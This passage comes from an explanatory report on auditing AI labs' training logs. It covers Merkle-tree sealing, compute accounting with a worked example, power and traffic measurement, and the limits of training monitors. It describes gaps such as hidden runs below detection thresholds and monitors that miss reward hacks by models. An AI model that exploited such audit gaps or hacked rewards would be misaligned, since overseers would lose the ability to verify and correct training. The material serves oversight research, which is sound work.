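| Activation checks in RL (Jaghouar and colleagues) | The stated model processed an episode | 32 billion | Episode generation about 1% slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | A training step was correct | 10 million | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model (Liang and colleagues) | The model gets a stated score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

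### Runs that never entered the log

A Merkle tree can prove that a record is in the log, but not that the log is complete. The chain of checkpoints helps reveal missing records for the released model, but labs also train experimental models and abandon some runs, and omitting those from the log would leave no gap in the chain.

Compute accounting can narrow this problem by comparing the computation in the log with what the lab's chips actually did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for customers of cloud providers:

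$$C = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform about $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the logged runs account for $9.8 \times 10^{24}$, about 5% is unexplained. But if the true utilisation is 38%, almost nothing is unexplained, and if it is 42%, the gap is 10%. Given this uncertainty, an auditor would notice a hidden run that used a quarter of the lab's computation but not one that used 1%. Bills from a cloud provider are especially useful because the lab doesn't write them.

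Physical measurements have limits too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter alone can't confirm it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre. This would make it harder to smuggle out the results of hidden work but would not directly prevent the work.

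*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including chip features, network and power measurements, whistleblowers and staff interviews. Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Their proposals are for governments that may be hiding entire data centres from one another. A lab's auditor has an easier task if the lab lets them see its job records and talk to its staff.

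### What sealed records leave open

Even a complete and genuine log doesn't show how well the monitor works. If the monitor misses 90% of hacks, a rerun will miss the same ones, so the auditor still needs to plant test cases. Sealing records of staff decisions as they are made would stop a lab from later fabricating a quick response to an alert. But an entry marked "fixed" doesn't show that the fix worked, or that the person who closed the alert had read it.

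None of the studies above describes a frontier lab using such records for its training monitors. Anthropic already logs every RL episode, so it has much of the raw material, and one of the researchers behind DiFR works there. Neither fact shows that the company seals its logs. A lab could start sealing its logs without waiting for exact replay or new chips, but sealing can only reveal changes made afterward. If a lab publishes its first root in January 2027, an auditor who arrives that summer can check that nobody has altered the records since January, but not that the records from 2026 were intact when the lab sealed them.
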